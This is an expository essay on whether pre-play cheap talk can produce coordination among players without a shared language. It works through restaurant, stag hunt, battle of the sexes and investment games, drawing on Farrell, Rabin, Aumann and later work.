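# Whether pre-play cheap talk can bootstrap coordination without a shared language

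## What is cheap talk, and what would it have to do for strangers?

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be verified by the listener. "I'm off to the Italian place" is cheap talk when two friends are deciding where to eat. Economists contrast it with costly signals, such as years of education, which set able workers apart because less able ones would find them too hard. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two extreme views of its worth, one that doubts anyone would tell the truth when talk is free and another that assumes people who can talk will settle on the best outcome open to them. Talk affects payoffs indirectly, through how people respond to it.

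Most of this debate assumes that the speaker and the listener share a language, but strangers may not. Two players may be able to make sounds or send symbols with no agreed meanings, and both may gain a great deal by matching their actions. Whether talk can help them depends first on what kind of matching they need.

### Two coordination games

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. A coordination game has several Nash equilibria, and each player wants to choose an action that fits the other's.

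In a simple case from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto work in the same building and want to eat together. Their town has three equally good restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they go to the same one and 0 otherwise. Meeting at any of the three is an equilibrium, and the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one over another. If each picks at random, they meet one time in three, so each gets 1 on average.

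There is also a worse option, a diner at the railway station, where meeting earns each of them only 1 and eating alone earns −2. Meeting at the diner is an equilibrium too, because if Susan knows Roberto is there, she does better to join him than to eat elsewhere. But it is not efficient. The efficient equilibria are those that give every player the most, which here means meeting at any of the three good restaurants. If the station is the place everyone in town thinks of first, Susan and Roberto might meet there every time and earn 1 each, the same as their average from guessing blindly among the good restaurants.

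Two intelligent people can't simply reason their way to the same table, because each one's choice depends on what the other expects. Susan should go to the second restaurant if she expects Roberto there. He will go if he expects her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Common knowledge would stop this regress. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late, but may think she is the only one who knows. When a student says it aloud, the others learn nothing new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that the whole class knows, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

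An announcement has this power only among people who understand it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and says "It was my fault". He and the guest already know that, but his words add to what each knows about the other, provided he knows that she will take them as he means them.

The second game is the stag hunt. Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt stag, which they can only catch together, or rabbits, which each can catch alone. The payoffs below come from the game theorist Robert Aumann, and Farrell and Rabin named the hunters Artemis and Calliope. Artemis's payoff is listed first in each cell.

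| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The efficient equilibrium is for both hunters to hunt stag. Both hunting rabbits is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would reduce their payoff from 7 to 0.

Let p be the probability Artemis assigns to Calliope hunting stag. Hunting stag then gives Artemis 9p on average, and hunting rabbits gives her 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p. Stag is at least as good when 9p ≥ 7 + p, or p ≥ 7/8. The threshold is high because, compared with hunting rabbits, Artemis gains only 1 from hunting stag if Calliope does too, and loses 7 if Calliope doesn't. At exactly 7/8 a hunter is indifferent, so there is a third equilibrium in which each hunts stag with that probability. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, used the same game with every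 payoff multiplied by ten, which doesn't change the threshold. In a milder version, the lone stag hunter received 50 instead of 0, which lowers the threshold to 2/3.

Game theorists call this tension risk dominance. In a two-action game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag yields an average of 4.5 and rabbits 7.5, so rabbits are risk dominant even though stag is efficient. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, use a finer measure, the "basin of attraction" of stag, which is how likely the partner can be to hunt rabbits before stag stops being worth choosing. In this game it is 1/8. They pooled eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants who could not talk, and found that people hunted stag more often where the basin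 was larger. Risk dominance alone predicted behaviour poorly. In games where rabbits were risk dominant, everyone was hunting stag by the eighth round in some sessions, and nobody was in others.

A message has to do different things in the two games. Susan and Roberto are happy to go anywhere good and need something to break a tie. Artemis and Calliope can both see from the table which outcome is better, but each needs a reason to be nearly sure that the other will play for it.

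### Adding a round of talk

Now Artemis can send Calliope one of two messages before they act. Calliope's plan must cover both messages, so she has four possible plans: always hunt stag, always hunt rabbits, hunt stag only after the first message, or hunt stag only after the second. Artemis's plan consists of a message and an action. Their actions determine their payoffs, as in the table above, whichever message Artemis sent.

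Talk therefore eliminates none of the old equilibria. Suppose Calliope hunts rabbits whatever she hears. Artemis's words then make no difference, so Artemis may as well pick them at random and hunt rabbits too. If her words are random, Calliope learns nothing from them and is right to ignore them. Neither gains by changing course alone. The same reasoning applies to the equilibrium in which both hunt stag and the one in which both randomise. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) conclude in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* that players who talk can still, in theory, fail to reach the efficient equilibrium, even though it seems natural that talking should help.

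In a babbling equilibrium, messages are unrelated to intentions and everyone ignores them. Such an equilibrium always exists when talk is cheap. Sobel (2007) notes in *Signaling Games* that this is true even when the speaker and listener have identical interests and therefore every reason to communicate.

Suppose Artemis has only ever babbled "yes" and "no", and one morning she says "stag". Within the theory, this surprise changes nothing, because there is an equivalent equilibrium in which the word is expected. In that equilibrium, Artemis sometimes says "stag" at random where she would have said "yes", and Calliope treats the two words alike. Every message is then in use, and the hunters behave exactly as before. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, note that the standard tools for discarding implausible equilibria therefore fail for cheap talk.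 These tools limit how a listener may interpret an unexpected message, which works for costly signals, but any cheap-talk outcome can arise with no message left unexpected.

The message stage adds equilibria. Suppose Susan can make three sounds, and Roberto goes to a different restaurant on hearing each. If she knows his rule, she makes the sound that matches her own destination and they meet every time, each getting 3 instead of 1. So coordination through talk is possible in theory, but so is complete failure, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one occurs.

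### Swordfish and sauerkraut

Farrell and Rabin use a hiring problem to show a further difficulty. In this example, the speaker talks about her ability instead of her plans. A company, Rayco, can offer Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. A high-ability Sally in the demanding job earns 2 for herself and 1 for Rayco. A low-ability Sally in the undemanding job earns 1 for herself and 3 for Rayco. If the job doesn't match her ability, both earn nothing.

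Sally has no reason to lie. In one equilibrium she says "my ability is high" when it is high and "my ability is low" when it is low, and Rayco assigns the job accordingly. It is also an equilibrium for her to say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, as long as Rayco understands this language. She could even say "low" for high and "high" for low, if Rayco reversed its reading too. Farrell and Rabin say there are "zillions" of such equilibria. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and one word for each level of ability, there are 999,000, and Sally ends up in the right job in all of them.

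Only babbling leads to a different outcome. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, its average payoff is 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so it always gives her the undemanding job. If Sally has high ability, she and Rayco then both get a payoff of zero.

The relabelling works in any cheap-talk game. Swapping two words in both the speaker's plan and the listener's rule preserves an equilibrium. Payoffs don't depend on the words themselves, so if nobody could gain by deviating before the swap, nobody can gain after it. This is why Lai and Lim write that only use in equilibrium can establish what a message means, and that introspection cannot reveal it. A player who knows the game perfectly and reasons without error still cannot work out from the game alone that "swordfish" stands for high ability.

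Susan can match her three sounds to the three restaurants in six ways, and all six codes are equally good. Suppose she has one in mind and Roberto, a stranger, treats all six as equally likely. Whatever sound she makes, he has a one in three chance of going to the restaurant she meant, the same as if she had stayed silent. Talking doesn't help them because there are several good codes and he can't tell which one she is using.

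Farrell and Rabin do not believe that real people are stuck in this way. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Rayco would have to misunderstand plain English on purpose to treat "I have high ability" as noise. This is a good answer to babbling among English speakers, but it does not help a pair with no usual meaning to start from.

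### Comprehension and credibility

Talk can therefore fail in two ways. The listener may not understand the message, or may understand it but have no good reason to believe it. Farrell and Rabin call these failures incomprehension and incredulity. They use "rich-language assumption" for the view that only incredulity can block talk, because the players already share a language in which they can express whatever they need. Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, had built a theory on this assumption, in which a common language makes the literal meaning of even an unexpected message clear and credibility is the only limit.

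Each failure can occur without the other. If Sally earned 2 in the demanding job whatever her ability, a low-ability Sally would also want Rayco to think her able, and she would say she was. Rayco would understand her claim but learn nothing from it. Susan and Roberto would have the opposite problem if they had no common language. Neither could gain by misleading the other, so trust would not be a problem, but Roberto still could not tell which restaurant Susan meant.

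Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, distinguishes non-understanding, where a listener cannot tell two messages apart, from misunderstanding, where the listener can tell them apart but gets their meanings wrong. Misunderstanding can do more damage in the stag hunt. If Calliope can't distinguish Artemis's messages, her beliefs don't change, and she will probably hunt rabbits and collect at least 7. If she thinks Artemis's word for rabbits means stag, she may hunt stag alone and get nothing.

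Suppose Calliope starts out thinking Artemis is equally likely to hunt stag or rabbits. To raise her belief in stag to the 7/8 threshold, she must hear something that a stag hunter would be seven times as likely to say as a rabbit hunter. A babbled message is equally likely from both, so it leaves her belief unchanged. Doubts about meaning also compound doubts about honesty. Suppose Calliope is 93 per cent sure that she has understood a promise to hunt stag, and 93 per cent sure that Artemis would keep such a promise, and that Artemis will hunt rabbits if Calliope has misread the message. Either doubt alone would leave Calliope willing to hunt stag, but together they reduce the chance that Artemis will do so to about 86 per cent, just under the 87.5 per cent Calliope needs.

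The two failures can look identical, since in both cases Calliope hears a message and hunts rabbits anyway, so researchers have to design experiments that distinguish them. Lai and Lim, for instance, gave some participants messages with literal meanings and others meaningless symbols, while keeping the payoffs the same. How far a promise to hunt stag deserves belief depends on whether the speaker, once believed, would want to keep it (a self-committing message), and whether she wants it believed only if it is true (a self-signalling one).

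### What bootstrapping would mean

Players bootstrap coordination when they reach it through messages that had no agreed meaning when they began talking. They can both know the payoffs, know that they will talk before they act, and be able to tell one symbol from another. But they cannot rely on a prior understanding that a repeated message means yes, or that whoever speaks first decides, because such an understanding is already a small piece of shared language and, like any convention, would itself need explaining.

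Cheap talk should be judged by whether players coordinate better with it than without it. If Susan and Roberto talk and then meet one time in three, as often as they would have without talking, it hasn't helped them. It also hasn't helped Artemis and Calliope if they would have hunted stag anyway.

Much also depends on how long the strangers have. With a single message before a single dinner, Roberto has to guess among six codes unless some feature of the sounds points to one. Over several exchanges, or many dinners, he can observe what Susan does after each sound, and a code might form. Blume's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that players become no more articulate or discerning as they talk. A common code would be enough for Susan and Roberto, because neither has anything to gain from misusing it. Artemis and Calliope would also need a reason to trust each other's messages.

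## How far does talk help players who share a language?

If Roberto understands every word Susan says, talk can fail only because he doesn't believe her, or because the two of them want different things and argue. Most of the theory of pre-play talk assumes this shared understanding. Its results give a benchmark for strangers, who would face the same problems of trust and rivalry after they had built a shared code.

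### Taking comprehension for granted

*Meaningful Talk* models listening as decoding a message and then deciding whether to trust it. The rich-language assumption makes the decoding automatic, so a message can fail only if the listener doesn't believe it.

Lo shows in *Language and coordination games* that a formal model of a shared language can assume very little about meaning. The listener may follow a recommendation or ignore it, but never inverts it. If Susan names the second restaurant, Roberto can go there or ignore her, but he can't treat "the second" as a code for the third. This rules out swapped codes of the swordfish kind. But every equilibrium outcome of the original game survives, because Roberto can still ignore her. To select among these outcomes, Lo needs a further step, which repeatedly discards strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

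A rich language can also make the outcome less efficient, as another of Farrell and Rabin's hiring examples shows. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco, the employer, thinks the two equally likely. If she reveals the answer, Rayco hires her for that task, and she gets 2 while Rayco gets 5. If Rayco has to guess, it does best to hire her as a well-paid manager who picks the task herself, and each gets 3. Sally always reveals the answer in one equilibrium, but this requires Rayco to interpret everything she might say as naming one task or the other. If she can say "I won't tell you" and be understood, she will, because she then gets 3 instead of 2. The joint payoff falls from 7 to 6. Farrell and Rabin think this would happen among English speakers, and they reject the idea that talk will reveal as much as incentives permit.

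### Why "I'm off to Eatery 2" is believable

In the restaurant game, Susan and Roberto each get a payoff of 3 for meeting at one of three good restaurants and 1 for meeting at the station diner. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Farrell and Rabin have Roberto test the remark with three questions.

If Susan is going there, she wants him to believe it, because she wants company. If she is going somewhere else, she does not want him to believe it, because he would then be in the wrong place. A message is self-signalling when the speaker wants it believed if it is true and does not want it believed if it is false. The same test would apply to a claim about a fixed fact, such as Sally's ability.

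The third question is whether Susan wants to go to Eatery 2 once she thinks Roberto believes her. This question arises only for plans, because talk can change what the speaker wants to do. Susan does want to go, because she expects Roberto to be there. Her message is therefore self-committing, meaning that her plan and Roberto's best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium of the game without talk.

Suppose it is common knowledge that players believe any message with both properties. Susan can then secure 3, the most the game offers her, by naming any good restaurant. She must therefore get 3 in any equilibrium where both players respond sensibly to every possible message. She can get 3 only by meeting Roberto at a good restaurant, so he gets 3 too.

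This is a strong result, since it rules out babbling, the diner and eating alone. Susan's guarantee depends on a shared language, but a shared language is not enough. She and Roberto must both know what the words mean and that credible messages are believed, and each must know that the other knows this.

Some promises fail both tests. Suppose two partners in a joint enterprise each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, while a slacker with a hard-working partner gets 8 and leaves the partner 5. Each would want the other to expect hard work, whatever they planned to do themselves. Neither would want to work hard even if believed, so a promise to do so isn't self-committing, as a credible message about plans has to be. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and Farrell and Rabin conclude that ordinary talk can't solve it for players who care only about these payoffs.

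Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, trace the optimistic view to a 1988 paper in which Farrell suggested that one speaker could get both players to hunt stag. He reasoned that "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. Aumann objected that the speaker would want the listener to believe it even if it were false.

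Farrell and Rabin also compare talk with focal points, options that players choose because they stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling made these famous with the problem of two people who have agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where. The most common answer at the time was Grand Central Station. A focal point is rarely the best place for a particular pair on a particular day. Farrell and Rabin find it surprising that economists gave so much attention to people who can't talk, when most people with this kind of problem can talk. Their comparison favours talk because Susan and Roberto want the same thing and only one of them is speaking.

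### When both players talk

If Susan says "Eatery 2" while Roberto says "Eatery 3", each message is credible alone, but together they don't settle where to go. Farrell and Rabin liken this to the "sidewalk shuffle" of two people who keep stepping the same way. With identical interests, more talk solves the problem. If both name a good restaurant at random until they agree, they match with probability 1/3 in each round, and the chance that they still haven't agreed after ten rounds is less than 2 per cent.

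Conflict makes this much harder. In the battle of the sexes game, Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers the prize fight. Pat's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Chris goes to the opera | Chris goes to the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Pat goes to the opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Pat goes to the fight | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the fight. If nothing marks either player as the one who gives way, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which they behave as mirror images, and without talk there is exactly one. Suppose Pat goes to the opera with probability q. Chris expects q from the opera and 2(1 − q) from the fight, and these are equal when q = 2/3. By symmetry, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They meet at the opera with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and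 at the fight with the same probability, so they meet 4/9 of the time. Each expects to earn 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get if both went to the other's favourite.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, asked what talk adds to a game of this kind. Pat and Chris now announce a destination at the same moment. If the announcements clash, they play the equilibrium without talk. If the announcements match, Farrell assumes that both players go to the place they named. This assumption depends on a shared language, because Pat and Chris have to know that they have named the same place.

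Let v be what each player expects after a clash, and let q now be the probability that Pat announces the opera. Chris can give way by announcing the opera, which yields 1 if Pat has said "opera" and v if Pat has given way too. That is worth q + (1 − q)v. Insisting on the fight is worth qv + 2(1 − q). The two are equal when

q = (2 − v) / (3 − 2v).

With v = 2/3, this gives q = 4/5, so each player insists four times in five and expects a payoff of 4/5 + (1/5 × 2/3) = 14/15. Their announcements match with probability 2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 8/25. In the other 17/25 of cases they meet with probability 4/9, so they meet about 62 per cent of the time overall.

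Setting v = 14/15 in the same formula adds a second round of talk, because a clash in the opening round now leads to that value.

| Rounds of talk | Chance that each insists in the opening round | Payoff to each | Chance that they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no talk | 2/3 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 14/15 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 16/17 | 254/255 | 0.664 |
| 3 | 256/257 | 65,534/65,535 | 0.667 |

The first round of talk produces most of the gain. With more rounds, the payoff rises towards 1 but never reaches it. In these equilibria a player is indifferent between insisting and giving way, so the value of the game equals the value of giving way. Giving way yields 1 if the other player insists and v if both give way, and v is always below 1, so the average is too. Extra rounds also make the players more likely to insist early on, because a clash does less harm when there is time to try again. Even with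 very many rounds, they spend about a third of their evenings apart.

Letting a fair coin choose the event would give each player 1.5 on average, and they would always end up at the same place. Farrell and Rabin point out that the players can simulate the coin by talking. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they don't. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't change the fifty-fifty odds. This is an equilibrium, but Farrell and Rabin doubt that it would emerge, because they expect each player to argue for the outcome they prefer. It also depends on a prior agreement that matching words mean the opera, which two players without a common language could not take for granted.

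Both would do better if only Pat could speak. Pat would announce the opera, Chris would go, and Pat would get 2 and Chris would get 1. Even Chris would get slightly more than from any finite number of rounds of two-sided talk in the table. Farrell and Rabin therefore qualify their case for talk over convention, saying that a rigid social rule may serve the players better when it is unclear who controls the conversation.

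Players lose more when the conflict between them is larger. If a player's favourite outcome pays a and the other outcome pays b, the same algebra gives a limiting payoff of b and a limiting chance of meeting of 2b/(a + b). With unlimited rounds of talk, Pat and Chris would meet 99.5 per cent of the time if the payoffs were 1.01 and 1, but only about 18 per cent of the time if they were 10 and 1, barely more than the 17 per cent they manage in silence. This fits Farrell's conclusion that even a small amount of conflict prevents complete coordination.

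Farrell's own setting was a market with room for one firm. In Rasmusen's (2001) *Notes on Item 30*, a firm that enters alone earns M, and one that stays out while its rival enters earns B. Each firm loses L if both enter and earns nothing if neither does. Without talk, each firm enters with probability M/(B + L + M). Setting M = 2, B = 1 and L = 0 gives Pat and Chris's game, where this probability is again 2/3. In the equilibrium with talk, if one firm says "In" and the other says "Out", the firm that said "In" enters. Rasmusen calls B > 0 an unusual assumption, since a firm that stays out would ordinarily earn the same whether or not its rival enters. It might hold if the two firms also compete in another market and entry here would raise the rival's costs there.

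### A floor under long conversations

Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, proved a more general result for two players who know each other's payoffs. If they talk for long enough, then in every equilibrium each player gets at least as much as in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for that player. For Pat, that equilibrium is going to the fight, which gives a payoff of 1, exactly the limit of the calculation above. Farrell and Rabin describe this minimum as what a player gets by giving up and telling the other, "You choose."

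How much this guarantees depends on the game. In the restaurant game every efficient equilibrium pays 3 to both players, so the floor is also the most they can get in equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes each player has a floor of 1, so together they are assured of only 2 out of a possible 3. In the stag hunt the only efficient equilibrium pays 9 to each hunter, so the floor would ensure that both hunt stag. But Rabin's model assumes, as *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* states, that players can reach voluntary agreements to play any Nash equilibrium. Anyone who doubts that Calliope should believe Artemis's promise doubts this assumption. The assumption also requires a lot of the players' language, because they need a way to propose, refuse and accept each equilibrium. The focal-points paper relaxes it by letting players negotiate over only some salient set of equilibria.

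Experiments give these models some support. Farrell and Rabin cite work by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which talk increased coordination in the battle of the sexes, and several rounds of talk increased it more than one round did. *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results* (2002) re-examined the Cooper data alongside earlier experiments on unstructured bargaining, and found both generally consistent with Rabin's model once the model included some restrictions based on observed behaviour.

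The size of talk's effect is less certain than its direction. Farrell's 2/3 baseline depends on inexperienced people randomising in exactly the right proportions. Ellingsen and Östling think this assumption makes some sense for the battle of the sexes but not for coordination games in general. In later work, Farrell and Rabin assumed only that players who can't talk choose something they could justify by reasoning about each other's rationality. In the battle of the sexes, this assumption allows any choice, so it gives no baseline for measuring what talk adds.

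An alternative, the level-k model, assigns each player a number of steps of reasoning. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player replies optimally to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Crawford (2018), in *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*, reports that most people facing a new game can't do the circular reasoning that equilibrium may require, and that simple rules like level-k describe them better. *Let's talk it over* reworked Farrell's and Rabin's analyses using a level-k model. It partly supports their assumptions about how players use language, but reaches very different conclusions about how effective talk is. It also suggests that the players' "agreements" fall short of a full meeting of minds, since two people can both say "opera" and both go for different reasons.

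### Talking without a deadline

Farrell's players have limited time to talk. Jamison (2020), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, removes the limit and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The players start with a common forecast of how people usually play such a game, which might come from custom. Both announce an action in each round, and credible announcements slowly shift the forecast. This works as in fictitious play, a learning model in which players predict an opponent's action from the average of past actions, except that Jamison's players average announcements because nobody acts until the conversation is over.

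In the opening round, an announcement is credible if the action belongs to some Nash equilibrium. After that, it must be a near-best reply either to the current forecast of the other player or to the other player's "appearance", the average of their credible announcements so far. Either player may also discard their appearance and start a new one. If the conversation settles down, each player enters the game with beliefs that match the other's appearance.

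Jamison proves that any conversation that settles down does so at or very near a Nash equilibrium, and that any Nash equilibrium can be the end point, including inefficient ones. Jamison also proves that if players avoid any way of conversing that never does better than an alternative and sometimes does worse, only efficient equilibria remain in two-player games without tied payoffs.

Consider a game in which matching on A pays each player 2, matching on B pays 1, and failing to match pays nothing. A is worth choosing if the other player will choose it with probability at least 1/3. Suppose custom favours B so strongly that the forecast gives A only a 5 per cent chance, and that this forecast carries as much weight as 100 announcements. If both players say "A" every time, each announcement is credible as a reply to what the other player appears likely to do, and after 43 rounds the forecast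 chance of A passes 1/3. If only one player says "A", that player can go back to B without loss, so saying "A" can only help.

Players also reach an efficient outcome in the battle of the sexes. A player who insists forever risks ending in the mixed equilibrium, and can avoid this while giving up almost nothing by yielding with a tiny probability in each round. With unlimited free rounds, one player eventually yields. Jamison applies the same approach to the stag hunt, arguing that rational players don't fear being tricked into hunting alone because they know the conversation will end in some equilibrium. That confidence comes from the model's rule for forming beliefs, and a wary hunter would not have it.

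Babbling disappears for a similar reason. The model requires players to believe every credible announcement at least a little, so they can't ignore each other forever. Jamison also concedes that a conversation may never settle down. And the model assumes a shared language, in which everyone knows which action an announcement refers to because they have a common history or culture. If one player swapped the labels, repeating "A" would push the other player's forecast towards B.

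### When preferences are private

Unlike Pat and Chris, the players in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) know only their own preferences. For example, two pedestrians walking towards each other both want to avoid a collision, but each has a private preference for passing on the left or on the right.

Heller and Kuzmics look for communication-proof equilibria. An equilibrium is communication-proof if the players, having talked and learned what the talk reveals, could not talk again and move together to an equilibrium that both prefer. Farrell's solution fails this test because after a final clash, Pat and Chris expect 2/3 each, but both would do better by going to either event together, which would give one of them 2 and the other 1.

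In the equilibria that pass, the players never miscoordinate, and when both prefer the same outcome, they choose it. Their messages reveal which outcome each prefers but not how strongly, because if strength of preference settled disagreements, everyone would have reason to exaggerate it.

Suppose each pedestrian's value for passing on the left is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and passing on the right is worth 1 minus that amount. A collision is worth 0. If they always pass on the left without talking, each gets 0.5 on average. If each first signals a preferred side, and they pass on the right when both ask for it and on the left otherwise, the average rises to 0.625, and neither can gain by misstating their preference.

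Talk achieves more in this result than in Farrell's because the players renegotiate until no joint improvement is left, which assumes they can make and understand new proposals. The result also depends on the payoffs, and Heller and Kuzmics find that it fails when some players have preferences like those in a stag hunt.

It is also fragile if the language is not shared. Suppose one pedestrian reverses the two signals, both when sending and when reading them, and neither pedestrian realises it. When both prefer the same side, they pass safely on the left, even if both wanted the right. When they prefer different sides, the one who wants the right mistakes the other's signal for agreement and goes right, while the other goes left, and they collide. This happens half the time, and the average payoff falls to 0.25, half of what they would get by keeping left without talking.

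## Why might a promise to hunt stag carry no information?

Susan's "I'm off to Eatery 2" is believable because she gains nothing by misleading Roberto. Artemis's "I'll hunt stag" is different, for reasons Robert Aumann explained in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), with the stag hunt that Farrell and Rabin later used.

Suppose Artemis has privately decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits, and 8 if Calliope hunts stag and leaves her all the rabbits. If Artemis has decided to hunt stag instead, she gets 9 with Calliope's help and 0 without it. Under either plan, she does better if Calliope hunts stag, so she has reason to say "stag."

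Calliope can also work out that she would hear the same promise from a stag hunter and from a rabbit hunter, so hearing it shouldn't change her estimate of what Artemis will do. If she thought stag 50 per cent likely beforehand, she still does, but she needs 87.5 per cent to hunt stag herself. As Clark and colleagues put it, the message reveals only what Artemis wants Calliope to do, and both hunters knew that already. Aumann concluded, in a passage Charness quotes, that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

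The title of Aumann's paper challenges the common view that an agreement to play a Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing because neither party gains by breaking it alone. Aumann argued that both hunters would gladly make the agreement whatever they meant to do next. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave efficiency priority over risk in their 1988 theory of how rational players choose between equilibria. According to Charness, Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that Aumann's arguments had persuaded him to use risk dominance alone.

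### Would Artemis keep her promise?

Artemis would keep her promise to hunt stag if she were sure that Calliope would hunt stag too, because she would get 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. But she might also make the promise while planning to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and 7 if Calliope hunted rabbits. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, correctly describes the promise as self-committing but not self-signalling. A common mistake is to confuse these two properties and say that the promise fails because Artemis would break it even if Calliope believed her.

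Even if Artemis would keep a promise that Calliope believed, she might plan to hunt rabbits because she doubts that Calliope will believe her. Let r be the probability that Calliope believes her and hunts stag. Otherwise, Calliope hunts rabbits. After saying "stag", Artemis expects 9r from hunting stag and 8r + 7(1 − r) = 7 + r from hunting rabbits, so she should keep her promise only if r is at least 7/8. If r is 1/2, she expects 4.5 from keeping it, 7.5 from breaking it, and 7 from honestly announcing rabbits, so she promises stag and hunts rabbits. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, describe a speaker like this, who expects the listener to ignore her but thinks there is some chance that the listener won't.

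Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will keep the promise, and Artemis should keep it only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will act on it. The promise therefore leaves them with much the same problem they had before anyone spoke.

Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling if the speaker chooses her action before her message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if she speaks first. If Artemis promises to hunt stag before deciding what to do, she might then expect Calliope to hunt stag and decide to join her. In the formal game the order makes no difference, because Calliope can't observe when Artemis decides and a plan is just a message and an action. Farrell's distinction is therefore a claim about psychology, which Charness tested by changing the order in an experiment.

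### The part played by positive spillovers

Artemis benefits from lying only because she catches more rabbits when Calliope hunts stag. Clark and colleagues point out that Aumann's argument does not apply when the safe action has the same payoff whatever the partner does. The table below varies a rabbit hunter's payoff when her partner hunts stag and keeps the other payoffs fixed.

| Rabbit hunter's payoff when the partner hunts stag | Gain from a false promise that works | Confidence in the partner needed to hunt stag |
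|---|---|---|
| 8 (Aumann's game) | 1 | 87.5% |
| 7 | 0 | 77.8% |
| 6 | −1 | 70% |

If the payoff is 7, a hunter who plans on rabbits gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth, so even a slight dislike of lying would make her honest. If it is 6, perhaps because two people are better than one at driving rabbits, a hunter who plans on rabbits wants Calliope to know it. Her promise to hunt stag is then self-signalling as well as self-committing.

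A game has positive spillovers when a player gains from the partner's cooperative action whatever the player does. Baliga and Morris note that many economic situations have this property. A depositor wants the other depositors to leave their money in the bank even when he plans to withdraw his own. Farrell and Rabin describe a firm that proposes to a rival that both cut output until one of them cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, this is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. But the proposer would like the rival to cut output for a while even if the proposer had no intention of cutting its own.

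Spillovers are separate from the danger of hunting stag alone. Hunting stag alone is less dangerous in the game that Charness used, so Calliope needs to be only two-thirds sure that Artemis will hunt stag before doing the same. But a rabbit hunter still gains just as much if the partner hunts stag, so Artemis has as much reason to lie as before.

### Speakers who will never cooperate

In Aumann's argument, Calliope considers the possibility that Artemis means to hunt rabbits. But if everyone expects both to hunt stag, Artemis has no such intention, so the argument is hard to state within equilibrium theory. Baliga and Morris solved this by giving the speaker private information, so that some speakers are bound to play safe.

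In their example, two firms decide whether to invest in new software. Investing costs 90, and each firm gets a return of 100 only if both invest. Each also gets a spillover x if the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. The spillover might be positive if one firm's investment raises local demand, or negative if one firm's new system makes that firm harder to do business with.

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not invest |
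|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests | 10 + x, 10 + x | −90, x |
| Firm 1 does not invest | x, −90 | 0, 0 |

A firm receives x whether or not it invests, so x does not affect its own choice. It should invest if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the other will.

Now suppose that firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and that only firm 1 knows which. At a cost of 110, it loses 10 by investing even if firm 2 invests too, so it never invests. Firm 2, whose cost is known to be 90, can be at most 80 per cent sure that firm 1 will invest. Its expected gain from investing rather than staying out is therefore at most (4/5 × 10) − (1/5 × 90) = −10, so without talk neither firm invests.

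Suppose x is −1 and firm 1 announces its cost before the two firms choose. If it says "low", both firms invest and get 9 each, and if it says "high", neither invests. A high-cost firm that said "low" would get −1 instead of 0, because firm 2 would invest and the spillover is harmful. A low-cost firm that said "high" would get 0 instead of 9. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium.

If x is 1, a high-cost firm that says "low" gets 1 instead of 0. Both kinds of firm would then say "low", which leaves firm 2 only 80 per cent sure that the cost is low, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium. Investment fails because the spillover gives the high-cost firm a reason to lie, even though joint investment is now worth 11 to each firm instead of 9.

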